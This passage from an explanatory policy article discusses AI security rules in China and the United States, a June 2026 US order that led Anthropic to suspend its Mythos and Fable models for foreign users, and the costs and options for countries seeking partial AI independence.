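Chinese rules have so far concentrated on other risks. Since 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment before offering many public chatbots, and the official tests deal largely with forbidden content, discrimination and privacy. Officials' concerns seem to be broadening. In September the state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned of threats that included hacking and risks to political and ideological security, and named Claude and GPT as examples of models that make it easier to find and exploit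 software weaknesses. In October China proposed to ban exports of AI technology for generating malicious software and to restrict exports of AI tools that search for weaknesses, according to Baptista.

American practice also has serious gaps. The Hugging Face intrusion happened inside a leading American company during testing, when safeguards for customers don't help. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that regulators pay too much attention to how companies release models and too little to how they run them. *Beyond Training* likewise criticises exemptions for internal use in the EU's AI Act. California's law partly fills the gap by requiring large developers to summarise for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

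The leading American companies probably offer stronger protection against misuse when people use a model through its developer's own website. The difference depends as much on whether a model's weights are open as on its country of origin, because American open-weight models can lose their safeguards in the same way.

### The June 2026 withdrawal

Closed models are easier to control, but the power to withdraw a model can harm legitimate users. On 12 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere. According to reports that Woodward and Rogoyski cite, someone had bypassed the models' safeguards, which exposed their full hacking abilities.

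The order also applied to foreign citizens working legally in the United States. Anthropic had no quick way to separate foreigners from Americans, so it switched both models off for everyone. Businesses in allied countries lost access without warning, including those that used the models through large cloud platforms. On 26 June the department exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos. Fable returned to international users on 1 July, after 19 days, with tighter safeguards.

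The United States had previously controlled chips, and in January 2025 it briefly planned to control the parameters of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The June order was new because it applied to the use of a running service, and foreigners' remote use of American software had not generally counted as an export. The French president said that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight.

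Woodward and Rogoyski compare this dependence with satellite navigation. The United States controlled GPS and could deny it to others in a crisis, so Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. A frontier model is harder to duplicate because it can fall behind within months, whereas a navigation satellite stays useful for years. The model's owner has to keep paying for new ones.

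### What countries without frontier developers can do

Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that training frontier models is out of reach for states that start with little AI capability, and that no country besides the United States and China is credibly on course to train them independently. Many national programmes also leave countries dependent on others. About 70% of the projects in the index they cite involve a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly committed about $148 billion to AI since 2024, but still relies on American chips and has accepted limits on its co-operation with China.

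They propose more modest kinds of independence. The table gives their rough costs.

| Kind of independence | What it involves | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | Running open-weight or licensed models at home for government and essential services | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Data | Legal control of data and the power to audit AI systems | Modest, mainly legal |
| National models | Adapting open-weight models to local languages and needs | Under $10 million per model |
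| Testing and skills | Staff who can evaluate, adapt and run models | Tens of millions of dollars a year |

The figures are plausible. At their large-cluster price of $30,000 to $50,000 per chip, the 64 chips for one copy of K3 would cost $1.9 million to $3.2 million, although a government would need many copies to serve a country. Adapting a model can cost even less. The larger model in *Thomson* took 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 88,000 hours on Nvidia's B200 chips. At an assumed $4 per chip-hour, that would cost roughly $350,000, not counting staff, data or failed experiments.

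For important services, Woodward and Rogoyski recommend two suppliers, preferably one American and one Chinese, and an open-weight model as a fallback. Organisations should store a copy of the fallback, own or reserve enough chips to run it, and practise switching over. A Chinese supplier may be unacceptable for defence or other sensitive work, so many organisations would have to rely more on the fallback. Woodward and Rogoyski also want governments to negotiate for published criteria, advance notice and exemptions for allies before the next order.

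Britain has already taken several of these steps, but Fable still stopped running for British users in June. The country has a respected testing institute and plans to expand its public computing power twentyfold by 2030, and a group of British companies is building an open-weight national model. But Britain's leading public supercomputer, Isambard-AI, draws about 5 megawatts, while a frontier training cluster draws 130 to 180.

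Critics may reply that such controls are futile because capable models spread anyway, and the tests of K3.1 Pro support them. About five months after Washington cut off Mythos 5, anyone with enough chips could download a Chinese model that matched it on three simulated attacks. Woodward and Rogoyski answer that controls that fail slowly still hurt the countries locked out in the meantime. Five months is a long time to defend a power grid with weaker tools than the attackers have, but the actual interruption lasted 19 days, which is much less serious.

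An older model would be good enough if hacking ability levelled off, but the results on AISI's hardest network make that look unlikely for now. Countries also have good reason to plan for another interruption, even a short one. The June order may have been an aberration, since Fable was back within three weeks and American companies earn a growing share of their revenue abroad. But the legal power remains, and a June executive order set up a standing process for the government to review frontier models before release.

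The open-weight fallback has political risks too. In July there were reports that the US government was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. A group representing 179 technology founders and companies lobbied against the restrictions, and Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others published a statement in favour of open models. China's draft export rules could also limit what its companies publish, depending on how officials apply them. Either government could stop new versions from reaching other countries. Those countries would keep the models they had already stored, but within a year these would be well behind in hacking ability.

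Woodward and Rogoyski warn against spending too much on AI at the expense of ordinary security. The AI-assisted attacks seen so far have mostly used familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched software and default passwords. They judge that a country with little money would almost certainly gain more protection from fixing these weaknesses than from training a model.
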